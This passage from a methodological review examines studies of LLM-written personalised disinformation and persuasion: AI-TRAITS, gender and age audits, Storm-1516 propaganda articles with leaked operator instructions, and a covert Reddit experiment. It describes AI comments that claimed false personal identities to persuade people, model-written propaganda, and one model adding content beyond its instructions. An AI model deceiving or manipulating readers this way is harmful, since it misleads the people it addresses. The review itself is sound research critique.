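The personalised prompts described the audience and included instructions to appeal to it through cultural references, be as specific as possible, name nationalities, and use regional and social detail. The generic prompts included none of these instructions.

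The rise in place names and ethnicity words is therefore mostly evidence that the models followed instructions, since texts that had to name nationalities would be expected to use words such as "American" more often. The same problem affects the technique count, because asking a model to appeal to a group through its culture comes close to asking for flag waving and appeals to values.

The AI-TRAITS prompts changed the audience and the amount of detail together, so the comparison also can't separate their effects. In the wind chime example, a model asked for vivid local detail, but given no description of any readers, might still name Eastmere, quote a proud grower and mention the village's traditions. A classifier could then find three extra techniques in the text.

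Other differences are harder to explain this way. The instruction named only the generation and did not mention nostalgia or internet slang, so the memory words for Boomers and the netspeak for Generation Z must come from associations the models had already learned.

Comparisons between audiences avoid this problem because every persona came with the same instruction. Texts for the far right averaged 4.51 techniques, texts for the far left 4.44 and texts for centrists 3.93. The stories, languages and models were the same for all three groups, so this difference of about half a technique is better evidence than the 42% figure that the audience matters. The audience's generation made much less difference, with averages from 4.17 to 4.36.

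Leite and colleagues interpret the political pattern as a sign that models understand that people with extreme views are more receptive to manipulation. A simpler explanation is that the models imitate how these people write, which includes more slogans and loaded language. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, and it gives no margins of error.

### Which texts the researchers kept

For these comparisons, Leite and colleagues used only the persona texts that an LLM judge had classed as personalised. They reasonably wanted to study successful personalisation, but the generic texts did not have to pass any such test, so the filter can create a difference between the two sets.

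The judge, a Qwen model, decided separately whether each text reflected the persona's country, generation and political orientation. Its average macro-F1 against human labels was 0.68, and its lowest was 0.63, for country. The human labels were themselves unreliable. Two annotators labelled each of 424 sampled texts, and Cohen's kappa was below 0.30 for 8 of the 12 combinations of language and attribute. It ranged from 0.59 for generation in English to −0.05 for generation in Hindi, where the annotators agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. A third person settled the disagreements.

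Leite and colleagues call the judge's reliability near-human. That may be true, but mainly because people agreed so little about what counts as personalised.

#### Selection between models

The judge accepted very different shares of each model's texts:

| Model | Reflects country | Reflects generation | Reflects politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 99% | 85% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 79% | 79% |
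| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 52% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 89% | 30% | 63% |
| Mistral Nemo | 93% | 30% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 | 72% | 15% | 48% |
| Llama 3 | 78% | 16% | 37% |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 64% | 23% | 37% |

A simple example shows why this matters. Model A uses five techniques in every text and model B uses two, whether or not the prompt contains a persona. With equal numbers of texts from each, the generic average is 3.5. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of A's personalised texts and 40% of B's. The average of the accepted texts is

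(0.9 × 5 + 0.4 × 2) ÷ (0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 4.1

Neither model changed its writing, but the personalised texts now appear to contain 16% more techniques because the filter increased model A's share of the texts.

Leite and colleagues did not publish technique counts for each model, so readers cannot calculate the size of this effect from the paper. The shares in the table give a rough idea of how large it could be. Suppose Grok-2 and GPT-4o always use four techniques and the other six models always use two. The average for generic texts is then 2.5. If the filter kept only texts that reflect the persona's generation, Grok-2 and GPT-4o would supply half of the remaining texts instead of a quarter, and the average would rise to about 3.0. If it kept every text that reflects the country, the average would rise only to about 2.6.

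The paper does not state how many of the three attributes a text had to reflect. Even under the rule based on generation, the two commercial models would have to use about five more techniques per text than the others to produce the whole increase of 1.27, which seems unlikely. A smaller gap is plausible, because Jose and colleagues found that GPT-4o used appeals to fear much more than Llama 3.1 when asked for propaganda. Selection between models therefore probably explains some of the 42%, but not most of it.

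#### Selection within a model

The filter can also favour some of a single model's texts over others, because a judge recognises personalisation partly from wording that the classifier also counts as a technique. For example, "We Eastmere growers take pride in our tomatoes" shows who the text is for and is also flag waving.

Suppose that half of a model's personalised texts contain two techniques and half contain four, an average of three. If the judge accepts 40% of the texts with two techniques and 80% of those with four, the accepted texts average 3.3. The paper doesn't provide the data needed to estimate this effect, which could be larger or smaller than the one between models.

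The remedy is to keep every text written with a persona in the comparison, even if it only weakly reflects the audience. Medical researchers handle a similar problem by analysing everyone who was assigned a drug, including those who never took it. The comparison then measures the effect of asking for personalisation, which is what a researcher can control.

Refusals cause a smaller selection effect of the same kind, since the models wrote the story without refusing or adding a warning for 82% of prompts with a persona and 78% of prompts without one.

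### One baseline for four languages

Leite and colleagues generated generic texts in all four languages so that they could compare the personalised and generic versions within each language. Their table of technique counts instead compares every audience with 3.01, the average for generic texts in all four languages combined.

The two sets also contain different mixes of languages. The generic texts were split equally among English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. Among the personalised texts, English and Russian made up a third each, because each was used for two countries, while Portuguese and Hindi made up a sixth each.

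This imbalance does not explain the overall increase. The personalised texts had more techniques in Portuguese and Hindi, the two languages with too little weight. If all four languages counted equally, as they do among the generic texts, the personalised average would be about 4.54 and the increase about 51%. This estimate assumes that each language lost a similar share of its texts to refusals, errors and the filter.

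The increases for single countries are much less reliable. India's 83% and Brazil's 66% look like evidence that models manipulate Indians and Brazilians more than Americans. But the generic texts in Hindi and Portuguese may also have contained more techniques than those in English. The published figures are consistent with exactly the same increase everywhere:

| Language | Personalised average | Generic average if every language rose by 51% |
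|---|---|---|
| English | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Russian | 3.77 | 2.50 |
| Portuguese | 5.01 | 3.32 |
| Hindi | 5.52 | 3.66 |

The four generic averages in the last column are hypothetical, but their mean is 3.01, the same as that of the real ones. If they were correct, the persona would have had the same effect in all four languages, and India's apparent lead would come from comparing Hindi texts with a baseline in which three-quarters of the texts are in other languages.

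Results from countries that share a language support this reading. The averages for the United States and the United Kingdom differ by only 0.18, and those for Russia and Ukraine by 0.05, even though the two countries were at war. The averages for different languages differ by as much as 1.8. The models may write differently in Hindi, or the classifier may assign labels more freely in a language for which it had no coded examples. Either would affect both generic and personalised texts.

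### Text length

A longer text has more room for different techniques, so a count of distinct techniques needs some control for length. Leite and colleagues report no such control and do not give separate lengths for the personalised and generic texts.

The only text length the paper gives is an average of 226.4 characters, which is about two sentences. This figure is probably a number of words, because the researchers set the models to produce at least 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which in English usually come to more than 1,000 characters.

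Length can have a large effect. Suppose each of the 11 techniques has a 10% chance of appearing in any paragraph. The expected number of distinct techniques in a text of n paragraphs is then

11 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This gives 2.98 for three paragraphs and 4.50 for five. If a model responded to a persona by adding two paragraphs in the same style, the increase would be larger than the one in AI-TRAITS, even though the text would be no more manipulative per paragraph.

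The researchers' bills offer an indirect check. Providers of commercial models charge by the token, and the paper lists what each set of texts cost to generate. Dividing by the number of texts gives the cost per thousand:

| Model | Generic | Personalised | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.56 | $2.71 | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3.82 | $4.02 | 5% |
| Grok-2 | $6.18 | $7.95 | 29% |

Part of each increase in the bill came from the longer prompt. The different mix of languages also affects the comparison, because some languages need more tokens for the same content. Still, the personalised texts from GPT-4o and Claude can hardly have been 60% longer than the generic ones. In the example above, a text 6% longer would contain 3.1 distinct techniques and a text 29% longer would contain 3.7, so length might explain a fair part of the increase in techniques for Grok-2 but little of it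 for the other two. The paper doesn't give comparable bills for the five open models. The filter could also have favoured longer texts, which have more room to reflect a persona.

The LIWC results are less vulnerable to this problem because they are percentages of each text's words.

### A smaller study in English

*Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* came out a year earlier and compared three levels of personalisation. Six models, also from 2024 or earlier, wrote news articles in English about six false stories. The prompt either described no audience, named one of seven groups, or named the group and added a detailed description. The groups were students, parents, seniors, rural residents, urban residents, European conservatives and European liberals. The models wrote three articles for each combination, 2,268 in all.

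The researchers had three LLM judges rate how well each article was personalised, from 0 to 3, but did not count persuasion techniques. Ratings rose when the prompt named the target group and rose further when it also described the group. Articles for European conservatives scored highest, and those for students and urban residents scored lowest.

People agreed more on these ratings than on the labels in AI-TRAITS. Five of the researchers rated 109 articles, and for 83% of them, all five agreed on whether the article was personalised at all. The average human rating also correlated well with the average rating by the LLM judges (0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The raters had an easier task than the AI-TRAITS annotators, because they worked in one language and had helped to design the study. The 83% figure is also not corrected for chance agreement.

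Personalisation, as rated on this scale, can overlap closely with persuasion techniques. An article that merely mentioned parents scored 1. To score 3, it had to appeal naturally to the group's values, beliefs or concerns. One article that scored 3, written for parents about insects in food, quoted a nutrition expert on the possible effects on children's health. A coder might well mark the quotation as an appeal to authority, and perhaps also as an appeal to fear. Keeping only high-scoring articles would therefore probably also select those with more techniques.

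The detailed descriptions were deliberately stereotypical. The one for seniors, for instance, included the line that they "respond well to nostalgic messages", so any nostalgia in the resulting articles might only reflect the description. In AI-TRAITS, the word "Boomer" alone was enough to produce nostalgia.

As in AI-TRAITS, the more personal prompts were also longer, and the researchers note that prompt length might explain some of their results.

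#### Newer models and more languages

*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026), a follow-up, used the same six stories with 16 open models, including newer ones such as Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The models wrote 17,280 social media posts in ten languages, some supporting the false story and some opposing it. One-third of the posts named no target group. Like the earlier study, the follow-up measured how well the posts were personalised and whether software could recognise them as machine-written, but not persuasion techniques.

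The results suggest that filtering would be an even bigger problem with this wider range of models. LLM judges found at least some adaptation to the target group in only 37% of the texts that were supposed to have it. On a scale from 0 to 3 that combined adaptation to the group and to the social media platform, Gemma 3 4B averaged 2.21 and Llama 3.2 1B averaged 0.01. A filter for personalised texts would discard nearly everything from the Llama model. Scores also varied by language, from 1.52 in English to 0.60 in Estonian.

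Macko's results also show that an effect of personalisation in English may not hold elsewhere. In the earlier study, detection software recognised 91% of articles as machine-written without personalisation and 88% with the most detailed prompt. Across Macko's ten languages, the share rose from 75% for texts with no target group to 78% for texts aimed at European conservatives. The difference could come from the languages, the models or the kind of text, so the technique counts from AI-TRAITS may not apply to other settings.

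Macko cites AI-TRAITS as showing that personalisation can make disinformation more persuasive. The paper's original and revised abstracts both make a similar claim. But Leite and colleagues counted persuasion techniques and words, and acknowledge that they did not test the texts on people.

### A fairer comparison

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by having the same model write three versions of each story in the same language:

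- a generic version;
- a detailed version, for which the prompt asks for concrete places, people and customs but describes no audience;
- a personalised version, for which the prompt asks for the same kind of detail and also describes the audience.

The detailed version could be set in the audience's country, which would separate the effect of a local setting from the effect of writing for local readers. All three prompts should specify the same length and strength of persuasion. Since models do not follow such instructions exactly, the researchers should also count techniques in an equal number of words from each version.

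Suppose the three versions contain 3.0, 3.8 and 4.3 distinct techniques on average. Comparing only the first and last would give an increase of 1.3, or 43%, similar to the AI-TRAITS result. Including the detailed version would show that 0.8 of the 1.3 increase came from asking for detail and 0.5 from describing the audience.

The researchers should keep every completed text, calculate the differences separately for each story and then average them. The number of stories matters more than the number of texts, because even a thousand versions of one story show only how personalisation affects that story. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 techniques across stories, 324 stories would give a margin of error of about 0.16, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.5. The researchers should also report the results for each technique separately, with error rates from hand-coded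 samples of all three versions.

Researchers could do much of this with the existing data. For every prompt and model, AI-TRAITS has three generic texts in each language, along with 150 personalised texts each in English and Russian and 75 each in Portuguese and Hindi. Leite and colleagues offer the collection to AI safety researchers, who could recalculate the increase within each model and language, without the filter and with an adjustment for length. But the collection has no detailed version without an audience. Anyone who generates one should probably generate all three versions again with current models, since the results for GPT-4o and Grok-2 may no longer apply.

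## Audits that change only the audience named in the prompt

The most reliable results from AI-TRAITS came from comparing one audience with another, because every persona was paired with the same instruction. Single-attribute audits rely entirely on such comparisons. Researchers give a model the same task many times and change only one attribute of the audience, for example from "male" to "female". Models write something different each time, so a difference between two texts may be due to chance. But if the texts for women are consistently warmer across hundreds of otherwise identical prompts, the change of audience is the likely cause.

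*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to social-science studies of discrimination, in which researchers vary a signal such as a person's name and see whether the person is treated differently.

An audit of this kind can be run without a generic text, but then it can't show which audience the model treats as the exception. If messages for women are warmer than messages for men, the model may have added warmth for women or removed it for men. In *Towards Equitable AI*, Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) compared 1,700 ChatGPT slogans for financial products, written for 17 demographic groups, with baseline slogans aimed at no particular group. They found that the themes changed with the group.

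### Climate messages by age and gender

For *Who Gets Which Message?* (January 2026), Tunazzina Islam of Purdue University asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 to write 50-word messages encouraging people to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. Each prompt named a gender (male or female) and an age group (18–24, 25–44, 45–64, or 65 and over).

In the first setting, the prompt gave no other context. Two genders, four age groups and two positions made 16 messages per model, or 48 in all. In the second, the prompt also named one of five US regions and a theme, such as patriotism or human health. There were five themes for fossil fuels and six for clean energy. Together, these combinations made 440 messages per model, or 1,320 in all.

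#### Word choice

Islam counted words from lists linked to gender stereotypes in the 48 short-prompt messages. The odds of an "agentic" word, such as "confident" or "ambitious", were 4.0 times as high in GPT-4o's messages for men as in its messages for women. The odds ratio was 1.4 for Llama and 4.2 for Mistral.

These ratios are calculated from only eight short messages per gender from each model. The formula adds one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. With 40 listed words in each set, just three agentic words in one set and none in the other would give a ratio of 4.3. The "masculine" list also includes "man" and "guy", and the "feminine" list includes "woman" and "lady", so greeting readers with one of these words adds to the counts.

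The odds ratios for age have a bigger problem. Islam describes them as comparing each age group with the other three, yet for warmth all four groups have odds ratios above 1.5 in all three models. The four groups can't all be well above the rest, so these figures can't be used as effect sizes.

In the larger set, Islam looked for the most distinctive nouns and adjectives. GPT-4o's included "adventure" and "pride" for men, and "home", "comfort" and "warm" for women. In all three models, the distinctive nouns for young adults were closer in meaning to words about innovation, and those for people over 65 were closer to words about tradition.

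#### Formality and emotion

A classifier rated messages for young adults as less formal than those for every older group, for all three models. Llama's messages for women were more formal than its messages for men (d = 0.31, calculated from the test statistic), but the differences for the other two models could be due to chance.

Another classifier gave each message a probability for each of 27 emotions and for "neutral". In Llama's messages about future generations, "caring" averaged 0.31 for women and 0.15 for men. In GPT-4o's messages on the same theme, "approval" averaged 0.39 for men and 0.31 for women. Islam tested two themes in three models, which makes 168 comparisons if every category was included. About eight would be significant by chance alone. The paper lists 25, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

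### The Persuasion Bias Index

Islam also combined three features of assertive language into a Persuasion Bias Index:

index = agency + certainty + 0.1 × number of commands

agency = (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) ÷ (high-agency verbs + low-agency verbs)

certainty = (certainty words − hedges) ÷ (certainty words + hedges)

High-agency verbs present someone as active and in control. Certainty words include "will" and "must", and hedges include "might" and "perhaps". A component counts as zero if a message contains none of its words.

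Suppose a message has three high-agency verbs and one low-agency verb, one certainty word and two hedges, and two commands. Agency is (3 − 1) ÷ 4, or 0.50. Certainty is (1 − 2) ÷ 3, or −0.33. The commands add 0.20, so the index is 0.37.

The table shows the averages by gender in the larger set. The d values are calculated from Islam's test statistics, with 220 messages per gender from each model.

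| Model | Index, men | Index, women | d | Certainty, men | Certainty, women | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.30 | −0.06 | −0.19 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.32 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.28 |

The differences are small, and all are statistically significant except Mistral's on the index. All three models actually used slightly more commands in messages for women, although only Mistral's difference was significant. The verbs provide little evidence about Llama, because only 70 of its 440 messages contained any verb from the agency lists.

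Most of the finding therefore depends on the certainty score, which depends on very few words. GPT-4o's gap of 0.12 would result if 27 more of the 220 messages for women contained a single hedge and no certainty word. Islam's list of hedges includes "can". One of GPT-4o's messages for older women scores −1 for certainty, the lowest possible, with the line "Together, we can ensure a sustainable world", which few readers would call hesitant. Changing "can" to "will" would raise the score by 2, as much as adding 20 commands. Recounting without "can" would show whether messages for women are more hedged or just contain more rallying phrases like this one.

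The results for age do not support the paper's general statement that messages for younger people are more assertive. GPT-4o and Llama scored highest on the index when writing for people aged 45 to 64, and Mistral when writing for people over 65.

Islam also concludes that adding a theme and a region widened the gaps between audiences. That may be true, but the study didn't measure the two settings in the same way. Islam left formality, emotion and the index out of the first setting because 16 messages per model were too few, and analysed word choice differently in each. A fair test would use the same measures on equally large sets of messages, with and without the theme and region.

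### A larger test of gender

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) gives better support for the gender pattern. GPT-4.1 wrote 150 prompts for everyday messages, such as asking a coworker to swap shifts, and 150 for political arguments. Each prompt had two versions that differed only in whether the recipient or audience was female or male. Thirteen models wrote the messages, and ten of them also wrote the arguments.

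An LLM judge scored the differences between the two texts in each pair in 19 categories, on a scale from −3 to 3. It saw every pair in both orders so that a preference for the first text would cancel out. Texts for women were generally more affectionate, polite, emotional and focused on relationships, while texts for men were more direct, goal-focused and reliant on logic. The overall gap was larger in GPT-5's messages than in those of the older GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 mini showed a similar pattern in 16 languages.

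Pauli and colleagues also checked whether the judge was responding only to gendered words. In Llama 3.3's arguments, 98% of the texts for women and 73% of those for men contained a word that identified the audience's gender. They replaced these words with neutral ones and ran the judge again. The results for the 19 categories were almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.99), so gendered words alone did not explain them.

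People who compared Llama's texts also chose the text for women as the warmer one more often. They often disagreed about individual pairs, with Krippendorff's alpha as low as 0.09. The difference therefore shows up across many texts, but a single reader might never notice it.

The instructions may have contributed to the difference, because they described the model as a skilled rhetorician who knows how to persuade different target groups. A model not given that description might adapt less.

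Changing the audience can also change the argument. When asked to oppose a carbon tax, Llama wrote to women about grocery bills and single mothers, and to men about job losses in male-dominated industries. An index of assertive wording would not capture this difference, but comparing the texts with a pool of evidence could.

These audits are also limited because they name the group outright. Tonneau and colleagues signalled the race of people asking for advice by a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. Changes in the models' answers were more alike for Black and white users whose race was signalled in the same way (an average correlation of 0.98) than for users of the same race signalled in different ways (0.66). In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the racial difference depended on the signal. They studied advice to the user, not persuasion aimed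 at a third person, but their result gives reason to doubt that "female" in a prompt has the same effect as a profile that only implies it.

### Real preferences or stereotypes?

If women do prefer warmer messages about energy, a model that writes warmer messages for them is adapting to its audience. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) draws on a psychological account in which stereotypes exaggerate traits that are more common in a group than outside it, but still uncommon within it. Suppose 12% of older people in the village of Eastmere play in the brass band, compared with 4% of younger people. Older people are three times as likely to play, but a message that assumes they all do is wrong about 88% of them.

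However, a large difference between texts does not prove that the model overestimates how much the audiences differ. Suppose 52% of women and 48% of men find an argument about health more convincing than one about cost. A writer who can send only one message to each group should use the health argument for women and the cost argument for men. The texts would differ completely, although the audiences hardly differ. Even with accurate survey figures, the writer would send 48% of each group the argument they find less convincing.

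Surveys can test more directly how the model represents the groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had models answer survey questions as members of the public and compared their answers with those of real people. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%.

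*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), by contrast, reports that replacing a simulated person's whole demographic identity moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and not reliably towards the group's real views. The two studies used different questions, models and prompts, so both results can be right. Neither result suggests that a model's simulation of a group can safely replace asking its members.

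Models may also write about a group the way outsiders do. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 answered as a member of a group, its answers were often more similar to outsiders' imitations of that group than to what its members wrote.

#### Asking the audience

The most relevant evidence on tailored texts comes from *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, in which El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues had models write advertisements for newspaper articles, aimed at men, women, young adults or older adults. For the same hiking article, a model might stress endurance for men and scenery for women. The researchers then showed 800 people in the UK, 200 from each group, one generic advertisement and three that a model had tailored to their group in different ways.

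The generic version was the most popular choice among men (42%), women (42%) and young adults (37%). Older adults most often chose a version with themes the model associated with their age, but only 28% of them picked it. These results don't show that most people disliked tailoring, because those who preferred it were divided among three tailored versions, and people could also state no preference. A choice between one tailored and one generic version would give a clearer result. The test also covered advertisements for only one article. Still, if the model had judged these groups well, a tailored version would probably have beaten the generic one in more than one group.

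To separate adaptation from stereotyping in the climate messages, researchers would need three kinds of data from the same audiences:

- survey answers about which arguments and tones people prefer, including how much members of each group differ among themselves;
- messages that group members wrote for their own group, on the same topic and at the same length;
- reactions from people who each read one version, chosen at random.

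*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals written by models with appeals that US participants wrote for their own demographic group. Coding both sets for persuasion techniques would show whether, for instance, women writing to women use as much warmth as a model does.

### From climate messages to false stories

These texts promote real positions on energy, ask for favours or advertise an article. None is disinformation, so the differences may not be the same size in false stories. A model writing about a fabricated claim may have fewer arguments to choose from, or more, because it can invent whatever suits the reader.

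This design also suits studies of disinformation. A researcher could keep a false story and its instructions fixed, change only the gender or age group, and add a generic version as a baseline. In the gender results, models seem to express more warmth when they write for women. The standard labels capture warmth poorly, so a technique count could understate the persuasion in those versions.

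## Texts from real campaigns and a covert field experiment

In an audit, researchers write the prompts themselves, so they know which audience the model was told to address. With texts from a real campaign, they usually have only the articles and can only infer why a text reads as it does. Occasionally, the people running a campaign accidentally publish part of the prompt along with the article.

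### French articles from the Storm-1516 campaign

Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian campaign that has spread invented news stories since 2023, many of them through CopyCop, a network of websites that imitate news outlets. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles that appeared on 84 such sites between December 2024 and December 2025. They compared these with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the same year, written by journalists for 12 mainstream French news sources.

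| Measure | Press | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of sentences with a quotation | 32% | 11% |
| Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Articles that share over half their sentences with another article | 2.5% | 10% |

The campaign articles were also vaguer and more negative. In one, the writer blamed the government's neglect of bicycle thefts for worsening an already critical economy. Icard and colleagues regard such passages as mixing exaggeration with appeal to fear, but they did not count individual persuasion techniques.

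Their finding that the campaign articles cited fewer sources is based on the quotation figure. The software searched for quotation marks, so it missed paraphrased sources.

The objectivity score is a ratio based on word lists and software that recognises names and numbers:

objectivity = factual markers ÷ (factual markers + subjective markers)

Factual markers are mainly names, dates and numbers. Subjective markers include evaluative words and first-person words such as "we" and "our". This would make the objectivity score awkward for comparing personalised and generic texts. In "We Eastmere growers take pride in our tomatoes", the village name "Eastmere" counts as factual, while "we" and "our" count as subjective. The personalised texts in AI-TRAITS had more place names and more words like "our", so their objectivity score could have risen or fallen without any change in how factual they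 were.

The campaign articles scored lower on objectivity in 19 of 20 topics, so a different mix of subjects does not explain the gap. But people wrote the mainstream journalism, while a model probably wrote the propaganda, so Icard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the differences to AI alone. Thin sourcing may simply be typical of propaganda sites. Icard and colleagues cite an earlier study of sites exposed in 2023, in which annotators found adequate sources in 35% of propaganda articles and 80% of mainstream ones.

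### Instructions left in the articles

Icard and colleagues had a Qwen model search the campaign articles for traces of a prompt. It flagged 238 articles, or 9%, spread over 50 of the 84 sites:

- 115 contained comments by the model on its task or its source text;
- 81, mostly on one site, had the model adopting a role, such as an expert with over 30 years of experience;
- 42 contained stray English.

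Probably fewer than the reported 50 sites published instructions. One example of stray English, an invitation to subscribe to new posts by email, could have come from the website's own template. The researchers also did not check the Qwen model's labels against human coding, and they describe the counts as approximate.

The most informative leak was a checklist at the top of a single article, describing how the model had carried out ten instructions. These told it to rewrite an existing article in French, leave out references to other media, condemn the French and Ukrainian leaderships and write positively about the Russian president. Several of the measured differences are to be expected from such instructions. Condemning people adds evaluative words, and leaving out references to other media probably reduces the number of quotations.

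The checklist suggests that the campaign's operators asked for much of the subjective writing and avoidance of sources in its articles. A researcher who had only the articles might attribute these traits to the model's own tendencies. Operators may also have asked for differences between personalised texts, such as more appeals to fear in articles for one audience than in those for another.

The instructions match the style only loosely. The checklist comes from one article out of 2,646, although the other comments suggest that similar instructions were in wider use. A ban on naming other media also does not require a model to drop quotations from politicians. In one case, the model seems to have gone beyond its instructions, which were to write about France's economic problems only if the source article mentioned them. According to its output, the article did not, but the model added some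 criticism of the global economy anyway.

Researchers could separate the operator's influence on the articles from the model's by giving the same source articles and instructions to several models. Features common to all the results would probably come from the instructions, and differences between them would come from the models. Ideally, the test would include the model the campaign used, but its identity is uncertain. Insikt Group, a threat-intelligence team, attributed the articles to versions of Llama 3. Icard and colleagues checked this using the idea that models make fewer changes when they rewrite AI-generated text. As predicted, all three suspected Llama models changed the campaign articles less than the press articles. But so did two Mistral models that nobody had suspected, and one of them showed the strongest effect.

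#### One site before and after it adopted AI

Wack and colleagues studied DC Weekly, an earlier site from the same campaign that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023, its operators copied articles from a few highly partisan sites almost word for word. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, and the site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier period before the change.

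The operators also started taking stories from a wider range of sources, including Fox News and Russian state media. They no longer needed articles that already had the right slant, because the model could add it. Model-generated notes left in some articles described the tone as critical of US support for Ukraine, or as favourable to Republicans and unfavourable to Democrats. Other notes scored source articles for importance, so the operators probably used AI to choose stories as well as rewrite them.

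The researchers' survey of American readers found no significant difference between the two periods. Articles from both raised agreement with their main claim above the baseline. But the survey used only ten articles from each period, all about the war in Ukraine, and the operators may have changed other practices at the same time.

### Covert comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March, and the moderators informed users on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts and let the moderators release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed this archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. They describe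 the experiment as discontinued, but also state that the posting had ended before the Zurich team contacted the moderators.

The Zurich team used three kinds of comment. Generic comments answered the post without information about its author. For personalised comments, another model first inferred the post author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The team generated the third kind with a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had changed people's minds on the forum.

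#### Whose identity?

Jaidka and Ahmed distinguish identity targeting, where a comment refers to traits of the reader such as religion, age or political affiliation, from identity adoption, where the writer claims to be, for example, a lawyer, an immigrant or a survivor of trauma. They also coded each comment's stance towards the reader's view, what authority it appealed to and whether it showed any of eight cognitive biases. The table gives the number of comments with each of the main features.

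| Feature | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identity targeting | 707 | 46% |
| Identity adoption | 657 | 43% |
| Disagreement or correction | 1,429 | 93% |
| Agreement or concession | 1,112 | 73% |
| Appeal to an outside source | 1,146 | 75% |
| Appeal to personal experience | 991 | 65% |
| Judging how common something is from vivid cases | 671 | 44% |
| Judging likelihood from a stereotype or typical case | 620 | 40% |
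| Answering an easier question than the one at issue | 619 | 40% |
| Dismissing contrary evidence (confirmation bias) | 374 | 24% |

1,030 comments (67%) used identity in at least one of the two ways, so 334 used both. The high rate of disagreement is unsurprising on a forum where people ask others to disagree with them.

Technique counts can miss identity adoption because the standard list of 23 techniques hardly covers it. A coder might mark "as a lawyer" as an appeal to authority, but "I grew up poor too", which is always false when a model writes it, fits no label well. It is closer to "plain folks", one of the seven devices from 1937.

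The count for identity targeting is probably too high. By definition, it should include only references to the reader, but some of the published examples refer to people under discussion. One comment about mental health was counted because it contained the word "teenagers", and another because it mentioned "American tourists" and "Europeans". Nothing in the examples indicates that the readers belonged to these groups. Classifiers that label every "our community" as flag waving make a similar error.

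#### How reliable are the labels?

Llama 3.3 assigned all the labels. For the cognitive biases, two people checked the model's labels on 400 examples. Cohen's kappa was 0.84 between the two people and about 0.9 between each of them and the model. These figures are far above those for most coding of persuasion techniques, but the task was easier because both people were judging the same labels the model had already suggested. The researchers had used the same 400 examples to improve the model's instructions, and they call the resulting accuracy an upper bound.

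The researchers tested the identity labels less rigorously. They read 100 comments, half with such labels and half without, and found no systematic errors, but they report no kappa. For positioning and authority, they rely on an earlier study that tested the same coding scheme on this forum.

The paper's summary also lists confirmation bias first among the most common biases, although it ranks only fifth of the eight in the counts. The coding rules largely exclude selective evidence from this category. A comment counted only if it demonstrably dismissed or suppressed contrary evidence, not if it just argued for one side without mentioning the other.

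Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI comments appealed to authority and disagreed more than people on the forum usually do. That may be true, but the figures for people come from earlier studies of other discussions. A fair comparison would use human comments from the same threads.

#### Personalised and generic comments

The released archive does not record which comments were personalised, so nobody can use it to compare personalised comments with generic ones. If the three kinds of comment were equally common, the overall identity-targeting rate of 46% could reflect a rate of 46% in each kind, or 100% in the personalised comments and 19% in the other two kinds.

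The published comments reflect an LLM judge's preferences as well as the habits of the models that wrote them, because the Zurich team generated 16 drafts for each post and had the judge choose the best. Suppose only 5% of drafts claim a false identity, but the judge always prefers one that does. The chance that at least one of 16 drafts contains such a claim is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, so more than half of the posted comments would claim a false identity.

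Unlike most published texts, these comments came with a sign of attitude change. Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view, and the AI accounts received between 6 and 12 deltas each, according to public reports. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with particular features earned more deltas. Forum users also invite others to challenge their opinions, so they may be easier to persuade than most people.

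### What published texts cannot show

The collection of French articles has no readership figures, so the articles might have had millions of readers or almost none. A count of persuasion techniques gives an article with ten readers the same weight as one with a million.

DC Weekly's slant was probably meant to suit a conservative American audience, but the site did not publish generic versions of the same stories. So researchers can't tell from the articles alone what the tailoring added, or whether readers would have reacted differently to a plainer text.

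Researchers can study only the campaigns that someone has noticed. The French collection contains articles from sites that investigators had already exposed, and only those still online when the researchers collected them. A careful operator would delete the model's notes before publishing and might also ask the model for subtler texts. If so, the known articles would be cruder than most campaign texts, and counting the techniques in them would overestimate how many such texts typically use.

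### The dispute over real-world effects

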